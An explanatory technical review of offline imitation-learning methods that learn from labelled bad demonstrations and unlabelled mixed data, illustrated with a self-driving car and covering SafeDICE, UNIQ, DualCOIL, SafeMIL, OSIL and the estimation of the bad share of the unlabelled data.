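# How offline training to avoid bad demonstrations fails: overcorrection, coverage gaps and mixed-quality data

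## Learning from recordings of what not to do

Imitation learning trains a machine-learning system to do a task using recordings of a person or another system doing it. The recordings usually show behaviour worth copying. A smaller body of research uses recordings of behaviour the system should avoid, such as accidents, traffic offences and toxic chatbot replies. In *SafeDICE*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) described this problem as "mostly unexplored", and several groups have since proposed methods for it. A system trained this way can copy bad behaviour that nobody labelled, lose good behaviour along with the bad, or face situations the recordings don't cover.

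### States, actions and policies

Suppose a company wants to build a self-driving car and has many recordings of human drivers. Most of the drivers drove well, but some ran red lights, and the company has labelled a few of those recordings as driving to avoid. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) gives red-light running as an example of a bad demonstration.

The car's *state* at any moment consists of its position and speed, the colour of the traffic light and the vehicles nearby. The car then takes an *action*, which is some amount of steering, throttle or brake. A *policy*, written π, assigns a probability to every possible action in each state. A *trajectory* is one complete recording, made up of the sequence of states and the action taken in each.

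Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a policy for control, lets the system try actions, scores each step with a numerical reward and adjusts the policy towards higher scores. Trial and error is dangerous when a mistake can hurt someone, as when a car runs a red light. People also have to define the scores, and Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) point out in *SafeMIL* that reward and safety penalties are hard to specify accurately for every time step. They name toxicity in conversation and surgical robotics as cases where the penalty is especially hard to specify.

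In *offline* learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot test its guesses in the environment before deployment. In the case discussed here, the recordings also carry no rewards or penalties. Jang and colleagues object to methods whose settings engineers must search for, because that means trying several settings in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

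The simplest offline method is *behavioural cloning*. It treats the recorded action in each state as correct and adjusts the policy to make that action more probable (formally, it maximises the average of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs of state s and action a). Cloning reproduces whatever the recordings contain. When Burnwal and colleagues cloned a mixture of safe and unsafe trajectories in six simulated tasks, the policy did the task well but incurred a high safety cost. Small errors can also carry the policy into states that the recordings do not show, where it has no recorded action to copy, a problem known as distributional shift.

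Most of the methods in this field therefore look beyond single actions to the whole pattern of where a policy goes and what it does there. The *stationary distribution*, also called the occupancy measure, describes that pattern. For a policy π it is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with t running from 0 upwards.

The formula takes the probability that the policy is in state s and chooses action a at step t, multiplies it by γ for every step that has passed, and adds up the results over all steps. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the values sum to one across all states and actions. Jang and colleagues set γ to 0.99, which gives the first hundred steps about 63 per cent of the total weight.

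Two drivers can behave identically at every red light and still have different stationary distributions, because one of them takes a route with more junctions. The distribution also reflects an action's later effects, since a driver who brakes earlier will meet different states afterwards. Dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the probability of each action in that state, which is the policy.

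### Return, cost and the worst runs

The training data contain no scores, but researchers test the finished policy in simulators that provide them. A test consists of many *episodes*, each one attempt at the task. *Return* is the total reward in an episode for doing the task, such as reaching goals or pressing the right buttons. *Cost* is the total penalty for unsafe events. In Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, the robot incurs cost when it enters a marked hazard or touches an obstacle. In the walking tasks that Jang and colleagues used, the safety limit applies to joint speed.

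Average cost can hide rare disasters, so several papers also report the *CVaR 10% cost* (conditional value at risk), which is the mean cost of the worst tenth of runs. Jang and colleagues, for example, tested behavioural cloning of the unlabelled data on a simulated two-legged walker. The resulting policy had an average cost of 152, between the averages for the good demonstrations (56) and the bad ones (378). But its runs varied widely. About 22 per cent broke the safety limit, and the worst tenth had an average cost of 531, well above that of the typical bad demonstration. The policy's return was similar to that of the other methods tested.

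Cost alone is no better as a guide, because a parked car has a cost of zero. Jang and colleagues therefore judge safety by cost and use return mainly to check that the policy has not degenerated into abnormal behaviour. But safe behaviour can itself lower return, by an amount that depends on the task. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, generated their data by training simulated agents with and without a safety constraint. In a task where a simple robot moves to a goal, the constrained agent earned a return of 25.3 and the unconstrained one 26.8, so the constraint made little difference. In a harder task, where a simulated car has to press buttons, the figures were 4.1 and 25.5. A low return in that task may be due to safe behaviour, and only a comparison with the constrained agent can show whether the policy has lost more return than safety accounts for.

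### What the data sets contain

The standard arrangement has two parts: a few trajectories labelled bad, and many more with no label, in which good and bad behaviour are mixed. In terms of stationary distributions, with one for each kind of behaviour,

d_unlabelled = (1 − α) · d_good + α · d_bad.

Here α is the *bad share*, the fraction of the unlabelled data that comes from bad behaviour. The company with the driving recordings does not know α, and no one has certified any of its recordings as good. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2025), in *No Experts, No Problem*, treat this lack of certified good recordings as the defining feature of the problem.

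Jang and colleagues used between 10 and 80 labelled bad trajectories and 2,000 to 5,000 unlabelled ones. For their walking and pole-balancing tasks, they trained one agent with a penalty for cost and another without, then recorded both. The two walkers earned almost exactly the same return (940 each when rounded), so "bad" in this experiment means skilled but unsafe. For the Safety Gym tasks, Jang and colleagues write in the main text that the bad demonstrations came from the constrained agent. This appears to be a mistake, because in the appendix those demonstrations have a mean cost of 108 in the goal task, compared with 14 for the good ones.

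In their Safety Gym experiments, Hoang and colleagues kept 1,600 unsafe trajectories in the unlabelled set and added 1,600, 400 or 100 from the safe agent, making 50, 80 or about 94 per cent of the set unsafe. For the driving company, the last mix would mean that sixteen of every seventeen recordings came from unsafe drivers.

A variant adds a few labelled good demonstrations. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, gave their method one expert trajectory, ten bad ones and, for the simulated walking and running tasks, a large unlabelled set with 30 expert trajectories mixed in. *DualCOIL*, the 2026 version of that work, uses the same three kinds of data. In the walking and running tasks, though, "bad" means incompetent, because the bad demonstrations come from agents that act at random or with middling skill. This matters when comparing results across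 papers, because a robot that acts at random departs from an expert at nearly every step, whereas a driver who runs a red light may depart from a careful one for three seconds in an hour.

Those three seconds show a limit of the labels. Each label applies to a whole trajectory, but a bad trajectory may contain good actions, as Hoang and colleagues acknowledge in *UNIQ*. The driver who ran the light probably kept in lane, signalled and left room for cyclists on the way there. The supposedly good recordings are mixed too. In the car-and-buttons task, the safe agent's mean cost was 51.6 against a safety threshold of 50, so some of its trajectories must have broken the limit. In *OSIL*, Burnwal and colleagues similarly criticise the two-way split behind the formula above, because real driving covers a range of safety and many recordings fit neither category.

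### Why start from bad examples

To collect good demonstrations, somebody has to find an expert, record enough of the expert's work and check that all of it is worth copying. Bad examples often get recorded without that effort, because people report harm when it happens. Jang and colleagues mention the black-box data from crashed vehicles and the toxic replies that chatbot users flag. Hoang and colleagues add medical treatments that led to poor outcomes.

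This premise is plausible, but the experiments do not test it, because the bad demonstrations in *SafeDICE*, *UNIQ* and *OSIL* all come from simulated tasks. Real reports would also be a skewed sample, since they would include crashes, which leave black-box recordings to examine, but miss drivers who run an empty junction at night. Such gaps matter even in simulation. When Burnwal and colleagues cut the number of labelled bad trajectories in one navigation task from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, performance gradually fell, which they attribute to thinner coverage of the bad behaviour.

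A bad example is also less informative than a good one. A recording of a careful driver braking at a red light shows what to do in that state, whereas a recording of an offender only rules out driving through at speed. The car could still brake smoothly, stop dead fifty metres early, swerve onto the pavement or reverse, and only the first of these is useful. The problem grows over a whole journey, because at every step there are many ways to differ from the offender and few that still get the passenger home. A policy could share no state-action pair with the bad recordings, beyond an unavoidable starting point, and still accomplish nothing.

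Bad demonstrations show a policy what to avoid, so it has to learn what to do from other data. In the variant with labelled good demonstrations, it can learn part of this from them. Otherwise it has to rely on the unlabelled recordings, which show how people actually drive but also include the bad drivers. Even with this data, avoiding bad actions can leave a policy with few good ones. Hoang and colleagues report that their *UNIQ* policy earned a lower return in the button-pressing tasks because avoiding the bad actions left "no high-return options" to pursue.

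### Three ways for the car to fail

The unlabelled recordings can mislead the policy. The company labelled a handful of red-light runners, but many more remain among the unlabelled recordings, and a method that treats those recordings as examples of good driving will copy them. In a test, such a car completes its journeys but often runs red lights.

Overcorrection happens when training a policy to avoid bad behaviour also removes behaviour the designer wanted to keep. The drivers labelled as bad examples were all driving through junctions, which careful drivers also do when the light is green. A policy pushed hard enough away from these examples stops driving through junctions at all, so it incurs few safety penalties but also earns a low return.

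A coverage gap is a state the policy can reach, or an action it can take, that does not appear in the recordings. For example, the car may arrive at a type of junction that is in no recording, good or bad. It may then stop or drive straight through, because nothing in the training data favours either choice.

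## How a bad demonstration becomes a training signal

The label "bad" applies to a whole trajectory, but a policy learns from single steps. Each method therefore has to turn a few trajectory labels into a number for every recorded state-action pair. The number is a weight, a reward or a cost, depending on the method.

Most methods finish with *weighted behavioural cloning*, which maximises the average of w(s, a) · log π(a|s), where w(s, a) is the weight of the recorded pair. A pair with weight 0 has no effect on the policy, and one with weight 2 counts as if it had been recorded twice.

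### Density ratios from a classifier

Several methods begin by training a classifier c, a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training moves the output towards 1 for pairs from the labelled bad trajectories and towards 0 for pairs from the unlabelled ones. Formally, it maximises

E_bad[log c(s, a)] + E_unlabelled[log(1 − c(s, a))],

where E is the average over the pairs in a data set. Because the formula averages each set separately, the ten labelled trajectories in the walking task of Jang and colleagues count as much in total as the 2,000 unlabelled ones.

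No classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, since the unlabelled set contains bad drivers too and the same action often appears in both. The best output for a pair depends on how common it is in each set. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives d_bad/c = d_unlabelled/(1 − c), and therefore

c(s, a) / (1 − c(s, a)) = d_bad(s, a) / d_unlabelled(s, a).

The right-hand side is the *density ratio*, which measures how much more often the pair occurs in the bad data than in the unlabelled data. An output of 0.5 means the pair is equally common in both, and an output of 0.8 means it is four times as common in the bad data.

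Suppose a fifth of the driving company's unlabelled recordings come from drivers who run red lights (α = 0.2), and three actions account for the following invented shares of all recorded steps.

| Action | Bad drivers | Good drivers | Unlabelled data | Density ratio | Output of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through on red | 1% | 0% | 0.2% | 5 | 0.83 |
| Driving through on green | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0.50 |
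| Braking for a red light | 0% | 1% | 0.8% | 0 | 0 |

The ratio shows when the offence happened, even though nobody labelled that moment, because good and bad drivers go through green lights equally often but only bad drivers go through red ones. The ratio cannot exceed 1/α, here 5, because bad drivers also make up a share α of the unlabelled data.

These values assume unlimited data. With only ten bad trajectories, a large network could memorise them and output nearly 1 for everything in them, including the lane-keeping and signalling. Jang and colleagues train their classifier with a gradient penalty, a term that makes memorising harder by discouraging sharp changes in output between similar inputs.

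### Subtraction and reweighting: SafeDICE and DWBC

SafeDICE takes the two-part formula for the unlabelled data, with its bad share α, and solves it for the good part:

d_good = (d_unlabelled − α · d_bad) / (1 − α).

Dividing both sides by d_unlabelled gives a weight for each unlabelled pair, which depends only on α and the classifier:

d_good / d_unlabelled = (1 − α · c/(1 − c)) / (1 − α).

In the driving example, running a red light gets a weight of 0, driving through a green light gets 1, and braking for a red light gets 1.25. SafeDICE estimates α from the classifier's outputs, so the engineer doesn't have to supply it.

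The estimate of d_good comes from a limited sample, so it may be one that no policy could produce. For example, it might contain many departures from a junction and hardly any arrivals. Instead of going straight from these weights to cloning, Jang and colleagues first search for the distribution d that is closest to the estimate and also satisfies a *flow constraint*, which requires the visits to each state to equal the episodes that start there plus the discounted arrivals from other states.

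They measure closeness with the *KL divergence*, KL(p‖q) = Σ p · log(p/q), which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and large when pairs that are common under p are rare under q.

To enforce the constraint, SafeDICE gives every state s a number ν(s), which a second neural network learns. (In optimisation, ν is a Lagrange multiplier.) The weight of each recorded pair then becomes

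w(s, a) = exp(r(s, a) + γ · E[ν(s′)] − ν(s) − 1),

where r is the logarithm of the subtraction weight and s′ is the next state. Roughly, ν(s) forecasts how closely the behaviour from that state onwards resembles good driving. An action that leads to states with a poor forecast gets a lower weight, even if the action itself is harmless. A driver who speeds up towards a light that is about to change can lose weight before committing any offence.

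The procedure trains the classifier, fixes α, and then alternates between updating ν and cloning the unlabelled data with the current weights. The labelled bad trajectories affect the policy only through the classifier and α. Performance in the walking task fell when Jang and colleagues removed either the flow constraint or the labelled bad trajectories.

Discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC) offers a simpler way to weight the unlabelled data. Xu and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for imitating experts, and Jang and colleagues adapted it by putting bad demonstrations where the expert ones had been. It trains a classifier D by minimising

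η · E_bad[−log D] + E_unlabelled[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_bad[−log(1 − D)],

where η is the engineer's guess at the bad share. The middle term treats all unlabelled pairs as good, and the last term cancels the part of it that comes from hidden bad pairs. The policy then clones the unlabelled data with weight 1 − D. (The classifier also receives the policy's current log-probability for the action as an input.)

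The best value of D is η · d_bad/d_unlabelled. If the guess for η is right (η = α), this is the probability that an unlabelled pair came from a bad driver. The weights in the driving example are then 0, 0.8 and 1, four-fifths of those that SafeDICE computes before it applies the flow constraint. Only relative weights matter in cloning, so DWBC and SafeDICE are equivalent up to that step. DWBC omits the constraint, and the engineer must choose η.

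Jang and colleagues tried eight values of η between 0.01 and 0.8 and kept the best. In the walking task, DWBC's cost averaged 106 overall and 378 in the worst tenth of runs, compared with 69 and 125 for SafeDICE. The gap may be partly because none of the eight values matched the true share, but the experiment without the flow constraint suggests that the constraint also contributes.

Both methods assume the unlabelled data has only two parts, one good and one bad in the same way as the labelled recordings. Suppose some unlabelled drivers stop at every red light but speed on motorways, and none of the labelled drivers speed. The density ratio for speeding is then 0, so subtraction gives it a weight of 1.25, the same as for braking at a red light, and the policy becomes slightly more likely to speed than it would be without the labels.

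In *UNIQ*, Hoang and colleagues object that the behaviour SafeDICE imitates may not be desirable. If the two-part formula holds and α is right, the remainder is good by definition, so the objection applies only where the formula fails, which may be often. In *OSIL*, Burnwal and colleagues used unlabelled recordings with a range of costs, and SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning in most of their tasks. They suggest that its two-part assumption is the reason, but they did not test this separately.

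### Repulsion: UNIQ

UNIQ looks for a policy whose behaviour is as far as possible from the bad demonstrations, rather than trying to recover the good part of the data. *No Experts, No Problem* (NeurIPS 2025) is very probably the published version of the UNIQ paper, because it has the same three authors, addresses the same problem and again describes the training as "cooperative inverse Q-learning". The mathematics below comes from the 2024 version.

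UNIQ adapts *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from recordings and trains a policy to maximise it. With expert demonstrations, the usual objective is

max over r, min over π: E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r).

E_expert[r] and E_π[r] are the average rewards of the expert and the policy. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when its choices are more varied, and ψ(r) is a penalty on extreme rewards. Researchers call this kind of training *adversarial* because reward updates widen the gap between the expert's average reward and the policy's, while policy updates narrow it.

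With bad demonstrations, Hoang and colleagues change the objective to

min over r, min over π: E_bad[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) + ψ(r).

The reward should now be low for the bad demonstrations and high for the policy's own behaviour, and the policy should earn as much of that reward as it can. Hoang and colleagues call this training *cooperative* because both steps widen the gap between the policy's reward and the bad drivers' reward. If the car stops at red lights slightly more often than the bad drivers do, the next reward function favours stopping, the next policy stops more often, and the gap grows. In ordinary imitation, the corresponding gap shrinks as the policy approaches the expert, so training has a natural end point. UNIQ has no such target, so the penalty ψ has to keep the objective from growing without limit.

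Solving for the reward shows that the policy maximises a statistical distance from the bad behaviour plus its own entropy. (The proposition in the 2024 paper subtracts the entropy, but this looks like a sign error, since the objective above favours higher entropy.)

Training two functions at once is awkward, so UNIQ expresses both through a single function, Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The policy chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q(s, a)). The value of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over actions, and the reward is whatever remains of Q after subtracting the discounted value of the next state: r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)]. The objective becomes

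min over Q: E_bad[r] − (1 − γ) · E[V(s₀)] + ψ(r),

where s₀ is a starting state. The first term lowers the reward for bad behaviour, and the second raises the total reward that the policy can expect from the start. The simplification has a price. Hoang and colleagues show that the objective is neither convex nor concave in Q, so training may settle on a solution that is not the best one.

The term E_bad[r] needs samples of bad behaviour, which are scarce. In two simulated running tasks, Hoang and colleagues had five labelled bad trajectories and 2,000 unlabelled ones. The density ratio lets the unlabelled samples stand in for the bad ones:

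E_bad[r] = E_unlabelled[(d_bad/d_unlabelled) · r].

In the driving example, each unlabelled step through a red light has a weight of 5, each step through a green light has a weight of 1, and braking for a red light has a weight of 0. The weighted average equals the average over bad drivers. To estimate the ratio, UNIQ trains two networks and divides one output by the other. The optimal outputs under their objective are c and 1 − c, so this gives the same ratio as before.

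This gives UNIQ many more samples on which to evaluate its reward, but no extra information about which behaviour is bad. That information still comes from the five labelled trajectories, so if they contain no tailgating, the ratio for tailgating will be close to zero.

In practice, the policy UNIQ learns depends on the quality of the unlabelled data, although Hoang and colleagues argue that the density ratio makes the result independent of it. The equation holds for any unlabelled data that include the bad behaviour, provided the ratio is exact. But the practical version of UNIQ also averages the penalty ψ over the unlabelled pairs, and it obtains its final policy by cloning them with weight exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Hoang and colleagues added the cloning step because Q can greatly overestimate actions that the recordings do not contain. Cloning avoids such actions, but it makes the policy depend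 on what the unlabelled drivers did.

### Contrast: DualCOIL

With a few labelled good demonstrations, a method can have both something to approach and something to avoid. Hoang and colleagues gave DualCOIL's objective in the 2025 version of the work, where the method was still called ContraDICE:

min over d: KL(d‖d_good) − λ · KL(d‖d_bad).

Here d is the policy's stationary distribution and λ is the push weight. At λ = 0, the method only imitates the good demonstrations. A higher λ rewards the policy more for its distance from the bad ones.

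The objective is convex as long as λ is at most 1, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Subtracting a divergence usually makes an objective hard to optimise because it can create many local minima. Here, though, both divergences contain the same curved term, Σ d · log d. Subtracting λ times one from the other leaves (1 − λ) · Σ d · log d, and everything else is linear in d.

Hoang and colleagues then rewrite the objective around d_U, the distribution of the good and unlabelled recordings combined:

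(1 − λ) · KL(d‖d_U) − E_d[Ψ], with Ψ = log(d_good/d_U) − λ · log(d_bad/d_U).

Ψ acts as a reward that is high for pairs common in the good demonstrations and rare in the bad ones. The KL term keeps the policy close to the recordings, and its weight falls to zero as λ approaches 1.

The method then learns a function Q, much as UNIQ does. The exact derivation contains an exponential that can make training unstable, so Hoang and colleagues replace the exponential with a linear approximation. Each recorded pair then has a weight of exp(Ψ/(1 − λ)). With λ at one half, this is (d_good/d_U)² · (d_U/d_bad). A pair that is twice as common in the good demonstrations as in the combined recordings, and half as common in the bad ones, gets a weight of 8. If both ratios are reversed, the weight is 1/8. Training raises the reward of heavily weighted pairs, and a final round of cloning, with weights based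 on Q, produces the policy.

The objective includes a term that pushes the policy away from bad behaviour, but because all of these weights are positive, the algorithm imitates the recorded behaviour and gives the bad parts very little weight. It therefore depends heavily on the good demonstrations, and the experiments had only one. If the only good demonstration were a careful journey with no left turns, the estimate of d_good/d_U for a careful left turn would depend entirely on generalisation from other manoeuvres.

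### Ranking whole trajectories

Preference methods start from comparisons between trajectories. Jang and colleagues adapted one to bad demonstrations by assuming that every unlabelled trajectory is better than every labelled bad one. A neural network assigns a reward R(s, a) to each step, and R(τ) is the sum over trajectory τ. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard formula for pairwise comparisons, gives the probability that trajectory i is better than trajectory j as

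exp(R(τᵢ)) / (exp(R(τᵢ)) + exp(R(τⱼ))).

Training adjusts R to maximize the probability of the assumed rankings. The policy then clones the unlabelled data, weighting each state-action pair by R(s, a).

The assumption is false whenever the unlabelled trajectory also comes from a bad driver, which happens in a fraction α of the comparisons. On average, there is no real difference between the two trajectories in these pairs, so training on them pulls the two scores together and weakens the signal. A large network may instead memorise which trajectories belong to which set. Each comparison also covers hundreds of steps, so the network needs many comparisons to learn which steps made the difference.

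Compared with plain cloning, ranking lowered the average cost from 152 to 128 in the walking task. In the pole-balancing task, it raised the average cost from 184 to 230 and reduced return by about a sixth.

Hoang and colleagues tested a different preference method, inverse preference learning, with the same assumption about unlabelled trajectories. Its average cost was higher than plain cloning's in eleven of twelve Safety Gym comparisons. They attribute this to the many pairs in which both trajectories were bad. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the method fell furthest behind cloning when only half of the unlabelled trajectories were bad. With that mix, for example, its cost in the car-and-buttons task was 166, compared with 132 for cloning.

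### Learning a cost: SafeMIL and OSIL

Two methods from 2026 learn a *cost* for each step, which estimates how risky the action is. SafeMIL learns it by comparing groups of trajectories. This approach comes from *multiple-instance learning*, in which labels apply to groups of examples, called bags, rather than to individual examples.

Burnwal and colleagues form one bag by drawing K trajectories from the labelled bad set and another by drawing K from the unlabelled set. The probability that the unlabelled bag contains at least one good trajectory is 1 − αᴷ, where α is the fraction of unlabelled trajectories that are bad. If half are bad, five draws give a probability of 97 per cent. If sixteen in seventeen are bad, it takes 50 draws to reach 95 per cent.

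The cost network ĉ outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair. A bag's score is the average discounted cost of its trajectories:

Score(B) = (1/K) · Σ over τ in B, Σ over t, of γᵗ · ĉ(sₜ, aₜ).

Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula to push the bad bag's score above the unlabelled bag's. With K = 1, this is the ranking method with cost in place of reward. Larger bags make the comparison more reliable because the unlabelled bag's score is then an average over many trajectories, which are much less likely to all be bad driving.

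Burnwal and colleagues prove that the bad bag has the higher score with probability 1 − αᴷ, assuming that all bad trajectories have similar costs. The result depends heavily on this assumption. One good trajectory in a bag of 50 lowers the average by only a fiftieth of the difference between good and bad, and ordinary variation among bad drivers could easily hide such a small change. Increasing the bag size further would average out this variation.

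To save computation, SafeMIL fills its bags with short segments instead of whole trajectories. Some segments from bad trajectories will show good driving. Burnwal and colleagues accept these errors because the average cost of a large bad bag should still be higher.

The policy clones the unlabelled data with one weight per trajectory, w(τ) = exp(−Σ γᵗ · ĉ(sₜ, aₜ)/β), where β controls how strongly cloning favours low-cost trajectories. Every step in a trajectory has the same weight, so when a driver runs one red light, the policy also learns less from that driver's lane changes on the same trip.

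OSIL learns its cost from individual comparisons. Its cost model has an encoder, which turns each state-action pair into a list of numbers, and a linear function, which turns that list into a cost between 0 and 1. Burnwal and colleagues train the model on two objectives at once. The first is the Bradley–Terry ranking, in which each bad trajectory should get a higher cost than each unlabelled one. The second is a *contrastive loss*, which makes the encoder's outputs similar for steps from the same short segment and different for steps from different segments. Without the contrastive loss, the policies had higher costs across the six test tasks.

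The ranking contains the same false comparisons as before. Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it did not harm performance, probably because the unlabelled trajectories had a lower average cost. That difference would be small if nearly all the unlabelled drivers were bad.

The other addition is a *cost critic*, Q_c(s, a), which estimates the total future cost of taking an action and then following the policy. OSIL trains the policy by minimising

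−E_unlabelled[log π(a|s)] + λ · E[Q_c(s₀, π(s₀))].

The first term is ordinary cloning of all the unlabelled data, and the second penalises the policy's actions for their expected future cost. During training, the push weight λ rises when the policy's actions have higher estimated costs than the recorded ones and falls when they have lower costs. If the estimated cost of the policy's action is one unit higher than that of the recorded action in every starting state, λ is about 2.7 times its base value.

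Cloning everything makes sense only if the recorded drivers are good at getting to their destinations. Burnwal and colleagues support this step with a lower bound on the policy's return:

return(π) ≥ return(π_U) − (2ε/(1 − γ)) · √(max KL(π_U‖π)).

π_U is the policy that produced the unlabelled data, ε is the largest difference that a single action can make to expected return, and the maximum is over all states. The bound is loose. With γ at 0.99, a KL divergence of just 0.01 in one state already allows the return to fall by 20ε. In practice OSIL also replaces the maximum with an average, which the bound does not cover. It explains why staying close to the recordings should preserve return, but it guarantees little about any particular policy.

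The critic also makes OSIL less tied to the recorded actions than the methods that only reweight them. It can assign a cost to any action, including one that no driver took, so the policy can move towards an unrecorded action that the critic rates as safe. That rating may be wrong if the critic extrapolates poorly.

Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL was safer than the best earlier method by a factor of nearly 2.8, and *SafeMIL* reports a factor of 3.7 for its own method. Both papers' main comparisons include plain cloning, DWBC, a ranking method and SafeDICE, but neither paper compares its method with UNIQ or with the other learned-cost method. The two factors come from different summaries of the results, so they do not show that SafeMIL is safer than OSIL.

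The table lists what each method needs, what it computes from the bad demonstrations and which assumption it relies on most.

| Method | Data needed | Training signal | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDICE | Bad and unlabelled | Weight for each pair after subtracting the bad part | Unlabelled data consist of good behaviour and the labelled kind of bad behaviour |
| DWBC, adapted | Bad and unlabelled, plus a guess at α | Estimated probability that a pair is good | As for SafeDICE, with a guess close to the true α |
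| UNIQ | Bad and unlabelled | Reward that is low for bad behaviour | Behaviour far from the bad demonstrations is acceptable |
| DualCOIL | Good, bad and unlabelled | Weight that rises with frequency in good data and falls with frequency in bad data | The few good demonstrations represent good behaviour in general |
| Preference ranking | Bad and unlabelled | Reward from comparing trajectories | Every unlabelled trajectory is better than every bad one |
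| SafeMIL | Bad and unlabelled | Cost from comparing groups of trajectories | Bad trajectories have similar costs |
| OSIL | Bad and unlabelled | Cost for each step and a forecast of future cost | Unlabelled trajectories earn high returns and cost less on average than bad ones |

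## Estimating how much of the unlabelled data is bad

SafeDICE and DWBC both require a value for α, the share of the unlabelled data that is bad, but in many cases no amount of recorded data is enough to determine it.

### Why many shares fit the same data

Suppose a traffic light turns amber when a car is a certain distance away, and the driver can brake, coast or drive on. Good drivers choose these actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and bad drivers with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Half of the unlabelled recordings come from bad drivers, so the probabilities in the unlabelled data are 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35.

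The company can measure the unlabelled drivers and the labelled bad drivers, but it has no separate recordings of good ones. Each value of α it tries in the subtraction formula gives a different estimate of good driving.

| Assumed α | Brake | Coast | Drive on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 (true) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.583 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

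Every row fits the data perfectly, because mixing it with the bad drivers in the assumed share reproduces 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. The data rule out only shares above 0.583, which would require a negative probability of driving on. More recordings would measure the mixture more precisely, but all four rows would still fit.

The flow constraint in SafeDICE does not help either. The constraint is linear, and the unlabelled and bad distributions both satisfy it, assuming they share the same starting states. Any remainder without negative values therefore satisfies it too, so each row describes a policy that real drivers could have followed.

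Statisticians call this the class-prior problem in *positive-unlabelled learning*, which trains a classifier from labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of two. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of medical records, where patients without a note confirming a diagnosis may still have the condition. The positive class here is bad driving, and α is the class prior, its share of the unlabelled data.

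Garg and colleagues show how the ambiguity arises. Take some amount δ of the bad driving, up to α, and count it as good. The mixture becomes

d_unlabelled = (α − δ) · d_bad + (1 − α + δ) · d′,

where d′ = ((1 − α) · d_good + δ · d_bad) / (1 − α + δ). The left-hand side has not changed, so no test on the unlabelled data can tell d′ from d_good.

### When the data do settle the share

To determine α, researchers usually assume *irreducibility*, a condition that Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2010. It requires that good behaviour is not itself a mixture containing some of the bad behaviour. Let m be the smallest value of d_good/d_bad over all single state-action pairs. Irreducibility means that m is zero, or that the ratio gets arbitrarily close to zero. For example, bad drivers must do something that good drivers practically never do.

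*A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) requires that some observations have probability 1 of having come from the labelled class, which is equivalent to the strict version, where m is exactly zero. If good drivers never run red lights, each red-light offence in the unlabelled data certainly came from a bad driver. Bad drivers spend 1 per cent of their steps on this offence, so if it makes up 0.2 per cent of the unlabelled steps, α must be 0.2.

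The amber light offers no such evidence, because good drivers also drive through it a tenth of the time. The company cannot learn this from its data. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* that checking the condition would require a sample of the unobserved class, which is not available.

Continuous quantities such as speed can satisfy irreducibility without giving much usable data. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different means, where the labelled class varies at least as much as the other. Suppose good drivers average 50 km/h on a road and bad drivers 60, both with a standard deviation of 5. The ratio of good to bad density is 0.14 at 60 km/h and 0.0025 at 70, and keeps falling towards zero at higher speeds. But only about one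 bad driver in 44 exceeds 70 km/h, so an accurate estimate of α would depend on a few extreme recordings. Garg and colleagues state that, in the worst case, any estimator can converge arbitrarily slowly even when irreducibility holds.

All of this assumes that the labelled bad drivers are typical of the bad drivers in the unlabelled data. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) notes that most work on the problem assumes representative labels, a known class prior or both. The driving company may have neither, since reported offences are a skewed sample.

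### SafeDICE's estimate

Jang and colleagues set α to the smallest ratio of unlabelled to bad density over all pairs:

α̂ = min d_unlabelled/d_bad = α + (1 − α) · m.

Dividing the mixture formula by d_bad gives the second expression. Since m cannot be negative, α̂ is never below the true share when the densities are exact. Yao and colleagues prove the same identity for class priors in general, and show that the standard estimators have this upward bias because they all estimate the largest share that fits.

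For the amber light, the three ratios of unlabelled to bad density are 3.5, 1 and 0.583, so α̂ is 0.583. SafeDICE therefore recovers the last row of the table, (0.7, 0.3, 0), which gives driving on at amber zero probability even though good drivers did it a tenth of the time.

With any data, the pair with the smallest ratio gets a subtraction weight of zero, because α̂ is defined as the share at which nothing of that pair remains. (In practice, Jang and colleagues lower α̂ by 0.00001 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. In this example, that makes the weight for driving on about 0.00004, compared with 0.29 for the true α.) If good drivers never do what the pair describes, removing it is correct. Otherwise, the method overcorrects before policy training starts.

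Choosing the largest share that fits is a convention. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) describes it as choosing the class prior that makes the two classes as different as possible. The convention suits running red lights, but at an amber light it exaggerates the difference between good and bad drivers.

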